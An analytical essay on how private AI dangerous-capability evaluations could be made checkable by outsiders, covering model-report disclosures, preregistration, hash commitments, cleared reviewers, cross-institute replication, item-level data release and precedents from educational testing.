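*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies the STREAM standard to company reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, but they sent their assessments to the companies for comment before finishing. The company reports came out before the standard, so the results show what developers disclosed without the standard to guide them.

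Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, eight were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the remaining seven. None of the reports gave an example question, described elicitation in full, or stated what evidence would have changed its conclusions. Anthropic, for instance, reported results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether the questions tested memory for facts or the ability to plan. These findings are now old, and Reed and colleagues thought reporting was already improving.

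They also give an example of how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and its earlier model o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI had used a version with a single correct option per question. When SecureBio ran its recommended version, in which a model must pick every correct option, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. Readers could learn of the difference only because SecureBio, which holds the questions, tested both models itself.

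### Fixing the plan and the items in advance

Preregistration means writing down how a study will work before seeing any results, which stops researchers from choosing the analysis that gives the answer they prefer. AISI described its own version in October 2024. Its staff document, review and approve the experiments, and draft the report of results, before they start connecting to the model. The plan covers the risks under study, the test items, the human or model baselines, the scoring, and the kind of claims staff expect to make. AISI's research directors and outside advisers have time to comment on it.

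The plan gives only guidelines for the prompts, tool set-up and settings, because staff finalise these after they get access to the model. Testers therefore keep the most freedom over the choices that changed Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37 points. AISI could limit this freedom by fixing in advance how many set-ups it will try and whether it will report the highest score or the average.

AISI also did not say that it would publish these plans. Medical researchers register clinical trials in public databases, so anyone can compare the plan with the published paper. Outsiders cannot check AISI this way, even though it could publish parts of its plans without revealing anything about the questions. For example, AISI tests in three tiers, starting with automated tests that take a few days. If the results are worrying, it does a week or two of manual work and then, if necessary, several weeks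 of expert probing or studies with human participants. If AISI published the score that triggers each later tier, outsiders could see whether it had followed its own rule.

A tester can keep its plan or questions secret and still prove later that it did not change them. Before the test, it runs the file containing them through a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that produces the same one. A reviewer who later sees the file can recompute the string and check that it matches. Cryptographers call this a commitment scheme.

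A published hash can reveal the contents of a short file. An answer key for ten questions with four options each has 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible versions. Anyone could hash all of them on an ordinary computer and find the one that matches. The tester can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it and keeping the string secret until it shows the file to a reviewer.

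A tester can also commit to a set in a way that lets it reveal one item at a time. It hashes each item separately, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains. To prove that an item belonged to a set of 600, it has to reveal only that item, its random string and ten other hashes. A public lottery could then pick the item to be shown, so that the tester could not hand-pick the example.

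Commitments take almost no effort to make, but they prove little by themselves. An answer key with errors still has a valid hash. A tester could also commit to five different question sets and later mention only the one that gave the result it wanted, so it would have to list every commitment in a public register. A commitment is also useful only if someone eventually opens the file, and for hazardous items that person would need permission to read them.

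None of this proves that the run took place. In principle, a tester could prove that the committed items produced the reported score by using a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of showing that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its inputs. Charnock and colleagues say that such proofs, like secure enclaves, are probably not yet efficient enough.

### Letting a few experts read everything

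Governments already give security clearance to people who need to read secret material, and they could clear outside experts to read a private test. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries use when auditors visit, including on-site reading rooms, escorts and staff screening. These safeguards could protect a tester's questions from reviewers, as well as an AI company's secrets from testers.

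A reviewer could find out whether the set has serious problems by reading a random sample of it. If 42% of the items were faulty, as in FrontierMath, the chance that a sample of ten would contain no faulty items would be 0.58¹⁰, or about 0.4%. If 5% were faulty, a sample of ten would contain none about 60% of the time, and the reviewer would need 59 items for a 95% chance of finding at least one. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every fault. FrontierMath's own experts did not, so the reviewer should try to answer each question before looking at the key.

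Cleared reviewers can also judge whether the questions concern the steps whose difficulty actually stops people from causing harm, which no statistic shows. Their main weakness is that the public has to trust them. Few people know enough about dangerous pathogens to review such a test, and some of them will have helped to write it or will hope to work for the institute. A report of how many items the reviewers read, how they chose them, how many faults they found and where they disagreed would therefore be more useful than a bare statement that the test is sound.

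Each reviewer could also leak the questions, which is a good reason to have reviewers read a random sample instead of the full set.

### A second institute

Another government institute could repeat the test. The international network of AI institutes has published three joint testing exercises. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the third, which tested AI agents. That exercise was meant to improve testing methods and used mostly public items, so it is only indirect evidence about private ones.

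In the cyber part, AISI, the EU AI Office and an Australian team ran two openly released models on 40 tasks from Cybench and 79 from InterCode, both public sets of security puzzles. They first ran the same baseline, with ten attempts per task, to check that their set-ups matched. Each team then varied different settings. Removing a tool or rewording the prompt had no significant effect, and doubling the limit on how much text a model could process added almost no successes.

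The transcripts showed that the agents kept running into missing or incorrect files in the simulated machines. On InterCode, a keyword search found signs of this in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, but Seah and colleagues think the scores may be too low. The fault was in the test content, so nobody could have found it by reading the harness or its settings.

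Their report also contradicts itself. In the detailed results, the model labelled E did worse as the testers raised the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, while model F was unaffected. The summary of findings reverses the two models. An outsider can see that one version must be wrong. The tasks are public, but Seah and colleagues do not name the models, so an outsider can't rerun the test to find out which version is wrong.

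The part of the exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information compared two AI judges with human markers. On the Farsi tasks, which a Canadian team analysed, one judge disagreed with the humans in 22% of cases and the other in 27%. The true rates may be higher, because the human markers could see the AI judges' verdicts. A second institute can therefore catch scoring errors by marking the same transcripts again, ideally without seeing the first set of marks.

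Marking is often all that a participating institute does. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) used the published records of all three exercises to identify what each of the ten member institutes did. Each time, the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's institute wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but there is no record of it running a model in any of the three. There is no record of Canada's institute running one either, so a lack of money doesn't fully explain the pattern. Adan and colleagues point out that the records may be incomplete, and that both institutes may have chosen their roles.

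An institute that marks another institute's transcripts has to trust that the run happened as described. Adan and colleagues want each participant to have its own access to the models, to lead at least one part of the exercise, and to be free to publish separately. Those conditions would also make a joint test a much better check on the lead institute. Only some members have come close to meeting them. Australia's institute, for example, ran its own tests in both later exercises.

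To repeat a private test, the second institute needs the private questions, which adds to the risk of a leak. It would also repeat any mistakes in the answer key. It could instead write its own questions about the same ability and test the same model. Similar conclusions from two teams that had not seen each other's questions would be better evidence than two runs of one test. But writing new questions would take far more work, since AISI spent thousands of hours on its test suites.

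### Publishing results item by item

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* goes much further, proposing that anyone who reports a benchmark score should also publish, in a standard format, the text of each item, the test conditions, and every model's responses and marks. Testers already produce this data during a run but usually discard it or keep it private. To show that this is practical, the researchers built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10 million responses from 444 models to about 160,000 items.

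Some of the analysis this allows can be done without seeing the questions. One standard check is an item's discrimination, the correlation between models' marks on that item and their scores on the rest of the test. Suppose six models score 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80 on the rest. If only the best three get an item right, its discrimination is 0.88. If only the worst three get it right, its discrimination is −0.88, and the most likely explanation is a wrong answer key. An outsider could calculate this from a table of right and wrong marks that identifies each item only by a code number.

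On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, this method found items that did not separate strong models from weak ones, even though experts had reviewed the test. A government tester would have less data. AISI had tested just over 30 models by the end of 2025, and with 30 models, an item with a true discrimination of zero could easily get a value anywhere from −0.36 to 0.36 by chance. On a dangerous-capability test, a negative value could also mean that the stronger models refused the question, so the table would need a separate code for refusals.

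Outsiders can find other faults only by reading the test content. One OpenEval analysis examined simple deduction puzzles about which animals are afraid of which. The puzzles fell into three groups according to which models got them right, and the groups largely matched the answers, such as "sheep" or "wolf". Some models seem to have done well on certain puzzles because they tended to name certain animals. Without the answers, an outsider would have seen the three groups but not the reason for them.

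Even a table of marks can leak part of the answer key. A developer whose servers handled the questions already has its model's answers, and could use the marks to learn which ones were right. The tester can make this harder by labelling the questions with random codes that do not follow their order.

The usual objection to publishing whole items is contamination, but the paper argues that secrecy also makes contamination harder to prevent, because developers can't filter out items they don't know exist. As compromises, it suggests that a tester could hold some items back for later retests, give others only to registered researchers who accept conditions on their use, or publish everything after a fixed embargo, such as one round of testing.

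An embargo works when contamination is the only worry, because a tester loses nothing by publishing questions it won't use again. It doesn't work for a hazardous answer key, which stays dangerous. The paper asks for release only where it is legal and ethical, so it does not strictly conflict with withholding hazardous items, but it exempts the most dangerous tests from the rule that is supposed to make tests trustworthy. A tester could still publish the coded marks for those tests. It could also use an embargo to release items that are sensitive only for a while, such as a simulated machine whose flaw has since been fixed.

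### What school and university tests publish

Educational testers have faced the same conflict for decades. The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, tests 15-year-olds in dozens of countries. It publishes some questions after each round and keeps others secret so it can reuse them to measure change over time. It also publishes pupils' marks on each question, including the secret ones, under code numbers. The Danish statistician Svend Kreiner used these data to argue that a country's rank in reading depended heavily on which questions PISA counted. The organisers disputed his conclusion, but he could make the argument without reading the secret questions.

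This practice would also work well for dangerous-capability tests, because a coded mark reveals nothing about biology. But government testers have only a few dozen models, many from the same companies, whereas PISA has the marks of hundreds of thousands of pupils, who mostly sit the test independently.

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) measures what American pupils know. After each round, it releases some questions and keeps the rest for reuse. A federal law lets members of the public ask to see the current questions, which they must read in a secure setting without taking copies. The government may keep questions that it plans to reuse off the internet for up to ten years after their first use. For a test with dangerous items, the secure setting could admit only cleared reviewers, since a visitor can memorise an answer.

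NAEP's history also shows why testers keep old questions. In 1986 its reading scores appeared to drop sharply for some age groups, but researchers traced much of the drop to changes in the test booklets, including the order and timing of the questions. An AI tester that changes its harness settings between models can likewise mistake the effect of the settings for a difference in ability, and outsiders could catch this only if the tester publishes the settings.

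New York went furthest towards disclosure. Its 1979 truth-in-testing law, which took effect the next year, required the companies behind university admission tests to give candidates the questions and correct answers on request. The testing companies had warned that they would have to write many more questions. The Association of American Medical Colleges, which reused questions in its admission test, sued on copyright grounds and won an injunction in 1980. The case was still in the courts in 1991.

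Disclosure also exposed mistakes. In 1981 a Florida teenager, who had received the questions and answers from a preliminary version of the SAT admission test, proved that the answer key was wrong on a geometry question about two joined pyramids. The testing company's own reviewers had missed the error, and the company raised about 240,000 scores.

The New York law gave the questions to the people who took the test. For an AI test, the nearest equivalent would be giving them to the developer. A candidate who sees last year's questions usually gains little, because the next test has different questions and most of the people taking it are new. But an AI company submits a new model every few months, and can train it on every question it has received.

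The best reason for a test-disclosure law like New York's was that a wrong answer key could hurt candidates, so they would look hard for errors. In a dangerous-capability test, a wrong key that makes a model look safe doesn't hurt its developer, and the people the error puts at risk can't see the questions. Cleared reviewers would have to check the key instead, and somebody would have to pay them to look as hard as candidates would.
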